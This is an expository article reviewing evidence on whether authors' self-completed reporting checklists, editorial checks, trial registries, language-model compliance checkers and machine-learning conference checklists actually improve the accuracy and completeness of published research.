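Two patterns suggest that editors were the main cause. The first is that, within the same journals and over the same months, reporting rose most where editors had demanded an explicit statement, and much less for in vitro work, where no statement was required. (In vitro researchers may also have been less used to thinking about blinding.) The second pattern is in the reporting of antibodies, which authors often describe too vaguely for anyone else to buy the same one. Menke and colleagues note that authors rarely supplied standard identifiers when journals asked for them in instructions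 or checklists, but usually did when an editor asked directly. At *Cell*, which had no checklist, reporting of randomisation did not improve. But the journal did begin to require a standard table of reagents, and the share of antibodies that a reader could identify rose from 11% in 2014 to 97% in 2019. At *PLOS ONE* it rose from 23% to 32%.

This evidence suggests that a checklist enforced by an editor is much more likely to work than a checklist alone, but it is no substitute for a trial in which some authors have their forms checked and others don't. Macleod drew a similar lesson from NPQIP at a 2019 workshop, saying that "a checklist, on its own, is not enough".

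### What checking costs

Volunteers took 17 months to score the NPQIP papers, but an editor can work faster. In a pilot of a later 42-item checklist at 13 journals, described in the National Academies report, editors took an average of 24 minutes per manuscript. At that rate, checking the 5,000 or so animal studies that *PLOS ONE* published each year would take about 2,000 hours, roughly one full-time job, and checking every submission would take longer.

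Two people independently assessed 89 of the pilot manuscripts, and on some items they agreed hardly more often than chance would predict. Macleod suggested that more time per item might have helped. Clearly worded items matter as much as the time spent checking them, because an editor who misjudges whether a statement is adequate will pass incomplete papers and annoy authors whose papers are fine.

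By September 2018 the Nature journals were publishing the completed form, by then called a reporting summary, alongside each life sciences paper, and Nature Communications adopted the same rule that month. Readers of those papers can now compare the authors' answers with the text, which the NPQIP team could not do.

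## CONSORT: what happens when someone compares the checklist with the paper

In the animal studies, nobody scored the accuracy of the forms at *PLOS ONE*, and the NPQIP team never saw the forms that Nature's editors had read. For randomised trials in patients, researchers have compared completed CONSORT checklists with the papers. They have also run an experiment in which an expert checked some manuscripts against the checklist while others had only ordinary peer review. Nearly all of this work used CONSORT's 2010 version, which has 25 items split into 37 subitems, because the current version only came out in April 2025.

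### Journals that endorse CONSORT

A 2012 Cochrane review by Turner and colleagues, which pooled 50 studies, linked journal endorsement of CONSORT with fuller reporting. Shanahan, Lopes de Sousa and Marshall (2017), in *Simple decision-tree tool to facilitate author identification of reporting guidelines during submission*, write that endorsing journals had fuller reporting on 22 of 25 checklist items. The CONSORT 2025 statement gives the count as 25 of 27, but by either count almost all the differences favor endorsing journals.

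This is weak evidence about checklists, because a journal can endorse CONSORT without asking for a completed checklist. Shanahan and colleagues cite a later survey of 168 high-impact medical journals, in which 106 mentioned CONSORT in their instructions to authors. Of those 106, 42% said authors must use CONSORT and 38% required a completed checklist. Endorsing journals may also have more statistical reviewers or more experienced authors, and either could improve reporting without CONSORT.

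### Comparing the forms with the papers

*Trials*, *BMJ Open* and *PLOS ONE* publish the CONSORT checklists that authors submit, so anyone can compare a checklist with its paper. *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported* (Blanco, Biggane and colleagues, 2018) did this for 12 trials, picked at random from those the journals published between January 2016 and June 2017.

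CONSORT has extensions for particular kinds of trial, such as cluster trials, which randomise whole clinics or schools instead of individual people. Six of the 12 trials needed an extension, and none of the six used one, although the extensions had been available for years.

For the other six trials, Blanco and colleagues compared the form with the paper on six items that matter for judging bias. Only one paper matched its form on all six items. In the other five, authors had claimed to report at least one item that the paper left out, covered only partly, or reported on a different page from the one listed. (A wrong page number can be innocent, since the numbers refer to the submitted manuscript and nobody updates them after typesetting.) The most worrying mismatches concerned how authors had generated the random sequence and concealed it.

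Allocation concealment means that the people enrolling patients can't find out which treatment the next patient will get. A doctor who knows that the next place in the trial is for the placebo can hold back a patient who looks very ill until a place in the drug group comes up. The groups are then no longer comparable, even if the original list was random. Concealment is separate from blinding, which concerns who knows the treatment after assignment. Under CONSORT, authors should describe the mechanism they used, such as sequentially numbered containers, and any steps they took to hide the sequence.

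One team stated on its form that its paper reported this. According to the paper, there was a card for each possible order of the test conditions, and "a card was picked blindly for each participant". A reader can't tell from this whether anyone recorded the draw before testing began, or what would have stopped a researcher from putting an inconvenient card back. Blanco and colleagues object that picking a card does not guarantee that the allocation used in the analysis came before the treatment. An author could easily think the description answers the item, because it describes a physical procedure and contains the word "blindly". The stakes were probably low in this study, because participants seem to have gone through all the conditions and only the order varied. In a trial comparing a drug with a placebo, the same description would leave open the possibility that staff had chosen who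 got the drug.

Another paper reported that a nurse "randomly opened" an envelope containing the treatment, which describes how the nurse opened the envelope but not how anyone chose its contents. The checklist's wording may have caused some of the trouble with blinding. That item began "If done", so an author could think that a report of an unblinded trial didn't need to mention blinding. Blanco and colleagues suggested deleting those words, and under the 2025 version authors are simply to report who was blinded.

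With only six papers, the exact 95% confidence interval for the share of fully consistent papers runs from below 1% to 64%. Blanco's team offered the study as an illustration rather than an estimate.

Researchers have used larger samples to check something simpler, whether authors who say they attached a checklist actually did. In 2016 four BioMed Central journals began asking authors at submission to confirm that they had followed the relevant guideline and included a completed checklist, or to answer that no guideline applied. Shanahan and colleagues then searched each manuscript for a mention of a guideline, a checklist or the matching flow diagram. Of the first 300 authors, 91 had given the confirmation but mentioned none of these in their manuscripts, and for 26 of those 91 no guideline applied. Only 77 authors had visibly followed a guideline, and seven of them had followed the wrong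 one.

After seven weeks the journals added a link to a tool for finding the right guideline, and a second prompt for authors who answered that none applied. Among papers that needed a guideline, the share whose authors wrongly said none applied fell from 37% to 23%. But the share of authors who claimed to have followed a guideline without indicating which one rose from 29% to 36%. Shanahan and colleagues suggest that some authors may have switched to a different default answer when the wording changed.

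The study closest to a larger version of Blanco's comparison concerns STROBE, the guideline for observational studies. In *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors*, Bilgin, Öztürk and colleagues (2026) screened 189 rheumatology papers and found only 17 with a complete, accessible checklist. Five human reviewers and two language models judged the same papers item by item. Overall agreement among the reviewers, the models and the papers' own authors was 85%, and slightly lower on methods than on presentation.

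The 85% agreement is closer to the one-in-six result than it looks. If each answer on a form had an 85% chance of being right, independently of the others, only about 38% of papers would be right on all six items. The 85% also pools everyone's agreement with everyone else, including on easy items such as whether the paper stated its objectives, so it isn't an error rate for authors. Authors tended to agree with the junior reviewers on whether papers reported sensitivity analyses (repeats of the main analysis under different assumptions), while the senior reviewer and the models were stricter.

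The Danish survey of animal research adds three more forms: a full ARRIVE checklist, one covering only the methods items, and the journal's own. The authors had marked matters such as the animals' health as "not relevant" or left them out. Kousholt and colleagues could explain some of the answers only if the authors had spent very little time on the form or knew very little about animal welfare.

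These studies show that, even in journals with compulsory forms, authors sometimes tick a box for an item their paper lacks, and that these errors often involve the items that matter most for bias. None of the studies gives a good estimate of how often this happens.

### Helping authors to report more

If authors make these mistakes because the guidelines are hard to find and understand, better tools should help. The UK EQUATOR Centre, which promotes reporting guidelines, built GoodReports, a website that recommends a guideline and provides an easier checklist with explanations and examples. In *GoodReports*, Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2021) obtained two versions of each of 20 manuscripts, one from before its authors used the site and one that they then submitted to *BMJ Open* with the completed checklist.

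Fifteen of the 20 methods sections gained no items, three gained one each, one gained two, and one gained six. On average, manuscripts reported 57% of the required methods items before their authors went through the checklist and 60% after. In one case the assessors found none of the eight items in the methods section, but they saw only the title and methods, so the information may have been elsewhere in the paper.

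In a separate survey of the site's users, 74% said they had changed their manuscript after using the checklist. Some may have exaggerated, but the two figures don't directly contradict each other. The survey reached different people about a year later, and only 267 of the more than 10,000 who had received a recommendation answered this question. Satisfied users were probably more likely to reply, and a user who had corrected a sentence in the discussion could truthfully say yes.

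*Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting* (Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues, 2016) describes a randomized trial of a similar idea. The researchers recruited 46 journals that endorsed CONSORT but did not require a checklist. When a journal asked for revisions to a trial report, its letter linked to a website that randomly gave authors one of two tools. One group got a checklist that combined the main CONSORT items with those from any relevant extensions, and had to submit it to the editor. The control group got only a tool for drawing the flow diagram.

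The revised manuscripts in the checklist group reported an average of 51% of the items that experts had chosen as the most important and most poorly reported. The control group reported 47%, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −2 to 10 percentage points. The trial included 197 manuscripts instead of the planned 302, but the interval still excludes the 15-point gain the researchers had hoped for. The control group's average also shows how little a journal's endorsement of CONSORT guarantees, since all of these journals endorsed it.

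This result suggests that having the form while revising doesn't by itself explain why authors at the Nature journals did better than those at *PLOS ONE*. The WebCONSORT authors also got their checklist at revision, at journals that had no practice of enforcing one, and it made little difference. Timing may still matter. The comparison is also imperfect, because Hopewell and colleagues could not establish how many authors sent the completed form to the editor.

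Help with reporting may work better while authors are still writing. COBWEB, an online writing aid, gives authors text boxes that address CONSORT items and turns their answers into a formatted document. In a 2015 trial, students wrote up six sections of a trial report from a published protocol, and those who used COBWEB wrote more complete reports. This shows that prompts can reduce forgetting. But the students had the facts in front of them and no reason to hide a weakness, whereas a real author may have lost the record of how the randomisation worked, or may prefer not to describe it.

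In *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025) tried to test the idea on real papers. Their trial, GRReaT, randomised 130 authors who were starting to write up a study. Half received a Word template with links to examples and the relevant guideline's items built into its headings, and the other half were advised to use the relevant guideline. The researchers promised everyone a free check of the finished manuscript by reporting experts. Only 41 authors sent in a manuscript, and the researchers could use 37 of them.

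Authors with the template reported 57% of items completely, compared with 50% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from −5 to 18 points), so the template could have had a useful benefit or done a small harm. The groups may also no longer have been comparable, because 72% of participants were missing from the analysis. Although these authors had guidance from an early stage and knew that experts would read the result, the average paper in both groups still reported more than 40% of the items incompletely or not at all.

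### An expert check at *BMJ Open*

Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, tested the effect of checking manuscripts against their checklists. *BMJ Open* already required a CONSORT checklist, and the trial included only manuscripts that came with one. Both groups of authors had therefore attested to their reporting, and the groups differed in whether anyone followed up on what they had attested.

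Between October 2018 and April 2019, the researchers screened 62 reports of randomised trials. They excluded 34 that the journal had rejected without review and four that had no checklist, then randomly split the remaining 24 into two groups of 12. For one group, David Blanco, then a PhD student with two years' experience of research on reporting guidelines, used the author's checklist to find where each manuscript dealt with eight core items: the definition of outcomes, the random sequence, allocation concealment, blinding (two items), participant flow, losses after randomisation, and the results for each outcome.

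Blanco then wrote a report asking for whatever was missing, with an example of adequate wording for each request. If a manuscript described its trial only as "double-blind", for instance, Blanco asked exactly who had been blinded. The editor sent the report with the ordinary peer reviews. The other 12 manuscripts received only peer review. Two senior researchers scored the original and revised versions of each manuscript without knowing which group it was in.

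The 24 manuscripts initially reported an average of 4.6 of the eight items adequately, even though all came with a completed form. After revision, the average was 7.01 in the checked group and 5.68 in the control group. The gain from checking, adjusted for starting scores, was 1.43 items (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 2.58).

Those averages include six manuscripts, three from each group, that the journal rejected after peer review, so they had no revised version to score. Blanco and colleagues gave each a final score of eight minus its starting score, so a manuscript that began with two adequate items counted as finishing with six. They reasoned that rejecting a badly reported trial is an editorial success. This scoring is an odd choice for a measure of how authors respond, but they also published the results under other assumptions.

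| Treatment of the six rejected manuscripts | Gain from checking, in items (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Eight minus the starting score (main analysis) | 1.43 (0.31 to 2.58) |
| Left out | 1.75 (0.80 to 2.75) |
| Most favourable to checking | 2.62 (1.49 to 3.65) |
| Least favourable to checking | 0.03 (−1.45 to 1.63) |

The last row assumes, implausibly, that the three rejected manuscripts in the checked group would not have improved at all and that the three in the control group would have become perfect. Among the 18 revised manuscripts, eight of the nine checked ones improved and six reached the full score. Only three of the nine controls improved, by four items in total, and peer reviewers' comments had prompted three of those four changes. The simplest analysis, which leaves out the rejected papers, is probably the most informative.

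So there is randomised evidence that checking a self-attested form makes the document more complete, though it comes from 24 manuscripts, one journal and one checker. The check also came with precise requests, model answers and a letter from an editor who had yet to accept the paper, and the trial can't separate their effects. An expert's report without an editor's backing might achieve much less. Earlier trials fit this reading only loosely. Blanco and colleagues cite one in which an additional review by a statistician against reporting guidelines helped slightly, and another in which suggesting that peer reviewers use the guidelines did not help.

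The trial measured what the papers reported, and nobody looked at the underlying trial records. When an editor asks how staff concealed the allocation, an author without a good answer can admit that or make one up, and either reply would have raised the score.

Each check took 87 minutes on average, and poorly reported manuscripts took no longer than well-reported ones. Over about five months, 28 trial reports reached peer review at *BMJ Open*, so checking them all would have taken roughly eight hours a month. A journal of its size could manage that, but the checks covered only eight items of one guideline. Checking did not lead to more rejections, and no author missed the revision deadline.

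### False reassurance

An editor who sees a completed form may assume that somebody has dealt with the reporting. Blanco and colleagues suggested this in 2018 as one explanation for the inconsistencies that reached publication. If they are right, an unchecked form could be worse than none, because editors would read the methods less carefully.

When a journal requires a form from everyone, careful and careless authors both attach one, so its presence is little evidence of careful reporting (its likelihood ratio is close to 1). The manuscripts in the *BMJ Open* trial all had forms, but on average they still reported more than three of the eight core items inadequately. Whether forms make editors less careful is unproven. Testing that would require giving editors the same manuscripts with and without a form, which none of these trials did.

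Journals also make mistakes at tasks simpler than checking a form's content. In the GoodReports pilot, *BMJ Open* staff noted a missing checklist for 10 of 69 manuscripts, while Struthers and colleagues counted 16. Journals in WebCONSORT were instructed to limit invitations to randomised trials, but the researchers excluded 127 of 324 manuscripts, mostly because the study was not a randomised trial.

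Ordinary peer review isn't a dependable check either. In an earlier survey, editors told Blanco and colleagues that checking adherence to guidelines goes beyond a reviewer's role and might distract reviewers from a paper's importance and novelty. One easy remedy from the 2018 paper is to make authors update the locations on the form for the final version, which would give an editor an occasion to look at each passage. Another is to train editorial assistants to do the checking.

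### Can a language model do the checking?

Using language models to check papers is attractive because it is cheap. In *Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking*, Kataoka, So and colleagues (2025) had ten language models check systematic reviews against PRISMA, the reporting guideline for that type of paper. Most models cost less than $0.20 per review, the most expensive cost $0.60, and the slowest took under five minutes.

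The models varied a great deal in what they passed. The table shows results for three of them, with human reviewers' judgements taken as correct. A "pass" means that the model marked an item as reported.

| Model | Passed when reported | Passed when missing | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (10 reviews) | 77% | 14% | 5.4 | $0.18 |
| Qwen3-Max (120 reviews) | 95% | 51% | 1.9 | $0.03 |
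| GPT-4o (10 reviews) | 97% | 66% | 1.5 | $0.05 |

GPT-4o looks the most accurate to an author whose paper is complete, but it is nearly useless to an editor because it also passes two-thirds of the missing items. A pass from GPT-5 is real evidence that an item was reported, but GPT-5 also raises more false alarms. The typical review in this collection reported about 33 of 53 items. At the rates in the table, GPT-5 would catch about 17 of the 20 missing items and wrongly flag seven or eight that were reported. Someone would have to check the flagged items, but that should take much less time than checking all 53.

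Results for CONSORT were worse. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (He, Bian and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 models with expert judgements on 150 trials. One of the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave the right answer for 81% of items, but a program that marked every item as reported would have scored 70%. At finding items that were missing or inadequate, the best model scored 0.385 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of these items it found with the share of its flags that were correct. Part of the difference from the PRISMA study arises because only 15% of the CONSORT items were deficient, and when real omissions are rarer, false alarms make up more of the flagged items.

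Models often counted a description of how researchers had generated the random sequence as evidence that they had concealed it, much the same error as in the paper with the cards. They also tended to mark an item "not applicable" when the paper didn't mention it. If a trial report didn't mention any changes to the methods, for example, the models treated this as evidence that there had been none, whereas the experts counted it as an omission.

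Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles*, got better results by asking the model about one item at a time and requiring it to give its reasoning. Human reviewers rated 81% of its judgements on 70 papers correct, 10% partly correct and 8% incorrect. The reviewers saw the model's answers rather than scoring the papers from scratch, which may have made them more lenient. The team also dropped four items about events that may never have happened, such as changes to a trial's outcomes, because the model handled them badly.

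They then ran the model on 21,041 open-access trials, far more than people could have scored by hand. Average compliance rose from 27% for papers published before 1990 to 57% for those published since 2010. Only 16% of all the papers described how researchers concealed the allocation. The exact figures depend on the model's errors, but errors that would be unfair to an individual author are acceptable in a survey this large.

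Whether a paper passes a compliance check can depend on which model does the checking. Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston (2026), in *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, gave the same 20 published trials to three models. The average compliance score was 81% from ChatGPT-4o, 64% from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 55% from Claude Sonnet 4.6. A journal with a pass mark of 90% would have passed five papers using ChatGPT-4o and none using either of the other models. The study had no human scores, so it can't show which model was most accurate.

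Developers have since released stronger models, so current error rates are probably lower. But some of the disagreement comes from the guidelines themselves, and a better model won't remove it. Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials*, found that one model's accuracy was 87% when they took a published review's judgements as correct and 82% when they used their own. In GRReaT, two reporting experts often disagreed about whether a sentence was complete enough to count, and they needed meetings averaging at least an hour per manuscript to settle their differences. Bilgin and colleagues saw something similar with patients lost to follow-up. The models required an explicit statement, but an experienced reviewer could probably work out the answer from a flow chart.

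It would be sensible to have a strict model flag doubtful items and quote the relevant passages, and have an editor decide which items to send to the author. That could cut the 87 minutes considerably. None of these studies tried this on submitted manuscripts, so they don't show whether authors would respond as well as they did to an expert's report at *BMJ Open*. Like Blanco's check, it would also examine only the text. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that their model checked whether information was present, not whether it was accurate.

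## Trial registration: comparing the paper with a record made beforehand

Every check described so far compared a paper with a form or a guideline, so a false statement would have passed if it was complete and clearly worded. To catch a false statement, a checker needs a record that the authors can't change unnoticed once they know the results. Public registries provide something close to this for clinical trials.

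Researchers are supposed to register a clinical trial before the first patient joins, by posting a dated entry on a registry such as ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000. The entry states who can take part, how many people the trial will recruit, and which outcomes the researchers will measure. They name at least one primary outcome, the main test of the treatment, and usually several secondary ones. In 2005 an international committee of medical journal editors made advance registration a condition of considering a trial for publication. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (TARG Meta-Research Group, 2023) reports that thousands of journals now claim to follow that policy.

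With the registry entry, readers can check whether the outcome a paper presents as its main one is the one the authors planned. They would need the raw data to check whether the measurements are genuine.

### An invented example

Suppose a team registers a trial of a migraine drug with one primary outcome, the number of headache days in the third month, and nine secondary outcomes. The drug makes no difference to headache days, but patients who took it rate their pain in the second month as significantly milder. The team writes a paper that presents pain in the second month as the primary outcome and never mentions headache days.

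The team chose this paper's primary outcome, pain, after seeing which outcome had worked. Every number in the paper could still be correct, and it would satisfy a checker who had only the CONSORT checklist and the manuscript, because it defines a primary outcome and reports the result. At the usual threshold for significance, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing beneficial on any one outcome. With ten independent outcomes, the chance that it appears beneficial on at least one is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. (Real outcomes are usually correlated, which makes the figure somewhat lower.) Readers who believe the team picked pain in advance will greatly underestimate the risk of a false positive.

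This is called outcome switching, and anyone can spot it by comparing the paper with its registry entry. CONSORT allows a trial's outcomes to change if the paper reports the change and the reasons for it. Readers who know about the change can then give the result less weight.

### How often papers and registrations differ

The TARG group, which studies research practices, pooled 89 articles that compared publications with registrations or study protocols. Nearly all the articles covered medicine.

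| | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval | Studies compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies with a primary outcome discrepancy | 29–37% | 10–68% | 6,314 |
| Studies with a secondary outcome discrepancy | 50–75% | 13–95% | 1,436 |
| Studies disclosing a discrepancy, among those that had one | 4–19% | 0.3–74% | 620 |

The confidence interval is for the average across all such comparisons. The prediction interval is the range in which one new comparison would probably fall, and it is so wide because results varied between articles far more than chance would explain. The TARG group tested whether the discipline, the year, the version of the registration and several other features explained the variation in primary outcomes, and none clearly did. "About a third" is therefore a fair summary of the medical literature but a poor guide to any particular field or journal.

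The figure is not a rate of misconduct either. Some of the articles counted a change in the timing of a measurement as a discrepancy, and 57 of the 89 did not report whether the trial teams had disclosed their changes. Among discrepancies whose direction researchers could judge, 49–66% favoured a statistically significant result. Some teams probably chose outcomes based on their results, but many discrepancies did not help the teams that made them.

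### Writing to the journals

Readers who find a switched outcome can write to the journal. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) tested how well this works. They checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared each paper with a protocol from before the trial if one was public, and otherwise with the registry entry. They accepted any change that the paper declared.

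Even so, 58 of the 67 trials had undeclared discrepancies. Thirteen left out at least one planned primary outcome, and the papers added a total of 365 outcomes without identifying them as new. The team sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials.

| Journal | Trials checked | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 |
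| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The *BMJ* formally corrected one trial report. *Annals* corrected a statement that a protocol was available on request, after the company behind the trial refused to share it. The other letters led to no formal corrections. *The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to publish its letters, and its editors never commented on whether the outcomes had been misreported.

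CONSORT listed all five journals as endorsers, but the *New England Journal* replied that it had never required authors to comply. It also argued that it lacked space for every outcome and that interested readers could compare the documents themselves. Goldacre and colleagues point out that a comparison took them one to seven hours, and that journals had space for an average of more than five undeclared new outcomes per trial. *JAMA* considered inaccurate registry entries a matter for the people who run the registries. The *Annals* editors wrote that prespecification "is not an altar at which to worship" and cautioned readers against relying on the project's assessments.

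The editors had a point about severity, because the project sent a letter over even a single undeclared secondary outcome and did not assess in its letters whether a discrepancy affected the trial's conclusions. But the letters seem to have been factually accurate. The project logged 756 discrepancies, and the trialists and editors who checked its public data found two errors.

Twenty teams of trialists replied to the published letters, and Goldacre and colleagues' companion paper, *Qualitative analysis of researchers' responses* (2019), examines their replies. One team defended its outcomes by saying it had fixed them before unblinding, when it did not yet know which patients had received which treatment. This is a reasonable defence, since nobody can pick the outcome that favours a drug without knowing who took it. But readers can credit this only if the paper declares the change, and this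 trial had different outcomes in two versions of its registry entry and a third set in its protocol. Other trialists said they had not meant to manipulate their findings, but registration is supposed to spare readers from relying on such assurances.

### Looking before publication

Peer reviewers can do more than readers about a mismatch between a paper and its registration, because they see the paper while its authors can still change it, but most reviewers don't look at the registration. Mathieu, Chan and Ravaud (2013), in *Use of Trial Register Information during the Peer Review Process*, surveyed 676 people who had reviewed a trial in the previous two years, and only 34% had examined registry information. Syed (2025), in *Some Data Indicating that Editors and Reviewers Do Not Check Preregistrations*, read the published reviews of 201 articles in PLOS journals. An editor or reviewer had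 mentioned the registration for 43% of the articles, but had evidently opened it for only 14% and commented on how it compared with the paper for 10%. Some reviewers may have looked at the registration without mentioning it.

If reviewers don't check the registry because it takes too long, giving them the registered information might help. Jones, Adams and colleagues, in *Peer Reviewed Evaluation of Registered End Points of Randomized Trials*, tested this at 13 medical journals. The journals switched, in random order, to giving reviewers a data sheet, also visible to editors, with the trial's registration date, the date enrolment began and the primary outcomes registered at that point.

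The switch made no detectable difference. Among the trials the journals published, the primary outcome matched a clear registration made in advance in 40 of 105 papers before the switch (38%) and 27 of 68 after it (40%). After adjustment, the estimated effect was slightly negative, with a 90% confidence interval from −27 to 15 percentage points, so a modest benefit remains possible.

The score was also hard to improve. Of the 173 published trials, 56 had been registered late or not at all. No revision could have made those papers match an advance registration, so the journals could have raised the score only by rejecting them. In the other 117 trials, authors could have restored the planned outcome, but 50 of those papers still failed.

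*Discrepancy review* (TARG Meta-Research Group, 2022) gave each of 21 manuscripts at two journals an extra reviewer, whose job was to compare the manuscript with its registration. The reviewer listed the discrepancies and recommended how to deal with each, and the editor sent the list to the authors. The aim was disclosure, and the TARG group asked editors not to let the list influence their decision to accept or reject.

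The 12 manuscripts that the journals accepted had received 59 comments. Authors fully addressed 31 of these and partly addressed 10. They ignored 17, of which 13 were on just three manuscripts. Partway through, the group simplified the procedure to save time. The first version covered 18 features of a study and took a median of 105 minutes for a clinical trial, while the later one, built around eight questions, took a median of 28 minutes.

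This feasibility study had no control group, so some authors might have made the same changes anyway. Only five of the 18 journals the group approached agreed to take part, and three of those never sent a manuscript. Just two of the accepted papers were main reports of clinical trials, and both still had an undisclosed discrepancy in a secondary outcome. Reviewers agreed barely more often than chance on how important it was to fix a paper's discrepancies.

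Still, the contrast between the projects suggests that a prior record, whether a trial registration or an AI company's safety framework, makes a false or selective statement detectable but probably changes little unless somebody is assigned to check it and has the backing of someone who can insist on a correction. Goldacre's team checked closely but had no power over the journals, which mostly did nothing. Editors at the 13 journals in the data sheet trial could insist on corrections, but nobody was assigned to compare the documents. In discrepancy review, a dedicated checker compared them and an editor passed the checker's requests to authors, who acted on most of them. The randomised trial of an expert check at *BMJ Open* offers some support for this interpretation, though it concerned completeness. The TARG group has outlined a trial of discrepancy review itself, which would need about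 49 manuscripts in each group if the checks cut primary outcome discrepancies from 33% to 10%.

Software may reduce the work. *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) describes a free tool that retrieves the relevant passages from a registration and a paper, then has a language model judge whether they match on each feature the user selects. The user can open the passages behind each judgement. The developers consider the tool generally very accurate but are still evaluating it formally, which is difficult because researchers disagree about what counts as a deviation. They therefore plan to test whether the tool agrees with people as often as people agree with each other.

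### Vague, late and edited registrations

Researchers write their own registrations, so a registration is also a self-attestation. Its advantage is that researchers write it before they know which statements will suit them. They lose this advantage if they register late or write vaguely. Chen, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome*, looked up the registrations of 559 published trials. Four trials had no registration, 92 were registered after the study was complete, and 74 had a registration with a missing or unclear primary outcome. So for 30% of the trials, readers had nothing useful to compare the paper with. Of the remaining 389, a third had changed a primary outcome.

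Registries also let researchers edit their entries, which is useful because plans change and patients looking for a trial need current information. But a team could switch its outcome in both the registry and the paper, and the two would then match. ClinicalTrials.gov guards against this by keeping earlier versions, which readers can open through a "History of Changes" link, as its guide *How to Read a Study Record* explains. Since 2024, readers have been able to compare two versions side by side, according to the registry's *News and Updates* page.

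Holst, Haslberger and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, used these histories to study 1,746 trials at German university medical centres. In 23% of them, researchers had edited the primary outcome in the registry after the trial began. In 8% the edit was major, such as adding or dropping an outcome.

The team then compared 292 of the trials with their papers. The primary outcome had changed at some point in 161 of them. In 41 of those, the latest registry entry matched the paper, so a checker who read only that entry would have missed the change. Two of the 161 papers disclosed a change.

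The date of a registry edit shows when somebody changed the entry, which may be long after the team changed its plan. Forbes, Lackey and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials*, compared the first and latest registry versions for 54 trials and found substantive changes in 51, nearly all recorded after the main data collection had finished. However, the most common type of change made an outcome's definition clearer or more specific. The sample included only trials with results on the registry, and some teams may have clarified their definitions when they posted those results. Goldacre's team avoided having to interpret late edits by using the last version from before the trial began, when there were no results to see.

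## Machine learning: conference checklists and model cards

Machine learning borrowed its checklists partly from biology. In 2019 NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, began requiring authors to complete a reproducibility checklist partly inspired by *Nature*'s. Conferences on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text, introduced their own in 2020. These checklists matter because computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, where reviewers judge whole papers. But the field has nothing as widely used as a trial registry, so reviewers can usually compare a checklist only with the paper itself.

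Developers also document finished models on model cards, which usually have no editor or reviewer at all.

### What NLP authors said about their papers

Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 completed checklists from submissions to four conferences in 2020 and 2021. The items included the number of parameters in each model, the hardware used and a link to the code. Authors had to say whether their paper contained each item by answering yes, no or not applicable, but they did not have to include the information. Reviewers saw the answers, but the conferences did not publish them.

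To see whether reporting had improved, Magnusson and colleagues compared the checklist answers for accepted papers with an earlier hand check of 50 papers from EMNLP 2018, a leading NLP conference that had no checklist at the time. Reporting was higher in the later papers for 8 of the 10 items that both sources covered. However, the later figures come from authors describing their own papers, and Magnusson and colleagues warn that these self-reported rates probably overestimate what the papers contained. The 2018 rates may also be too high, because that sample included only papers with experimental results. Some of the improvement is probably real, but its size is unknown.

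Any improvement seems to have stopped quickly. Leaving aside changes to the form, the largest gap between any two of the four conferences averaged only 2.2 percentage points per item. Magnusson and colleagues conclude that reporting stagnated, though their data cover only about a year.

The checklist item on code gives a rough idea of how much authors overstate. At NeurIPS 2019, 38.8% of submissions claimed to provide code, but at least one reviewer confirmed this for only 27.7%. If NLP authors overstated to the same extent, the 46% who claimed to link to their code would fall to about 33%.

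The NeurIPS figures also allow a crude estimate of the likelihood ratio. If every team with code said so, and the reviewers were right about the rest, then about 15% of the teams without code claimed to have it, and the ratio for a "yes" is about 6.5. That is fairly good evidence given that the form was unpublished, but a link to code is unusually easy to check. The ratio may well be lower for items such as the number of training runs, which a reviewer would have to search the paper to check.

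Some authors apparently didn't read the questions. They answered yes to every item on 664 forms, about 6% of the total. Papers with more yes answers generally did better in review, but the acceptance rates for these all-yes papers were 3 to 10 percentage points below average. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of these authors ticked everything to get past the form. This guess is plausible, but they didn't check it by comparing the forms with the papers.

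Answering "no" on the checklist seems to have hurt a paper's chances of acceptance only a little. Across all items, the acceptance rate was 0.9 percentage points above average for yes answers and 0.7 points below average for no answers. The conferences accepted 39% of papers overall, and still accepted 29% of those whose authors admitted that they had collected new data but neither shared it nor described how they collected it. Authors therefore had one less reason to lie on the checklist, but it also gave them little incentive to improve their papers.

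### Publishing the forms

Magnusson and colleagues recommended making the answers public so that authors would be accountable for them. ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for the main NLP conferences, has since done so. According to its *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), each accepted paper now includes its checklist as an appendix, and incorrect or misleading answers can lead to rejection without review. ACL Rolling Review also threatens to reject submissions that systematically fail to give either a section reference or a justification.

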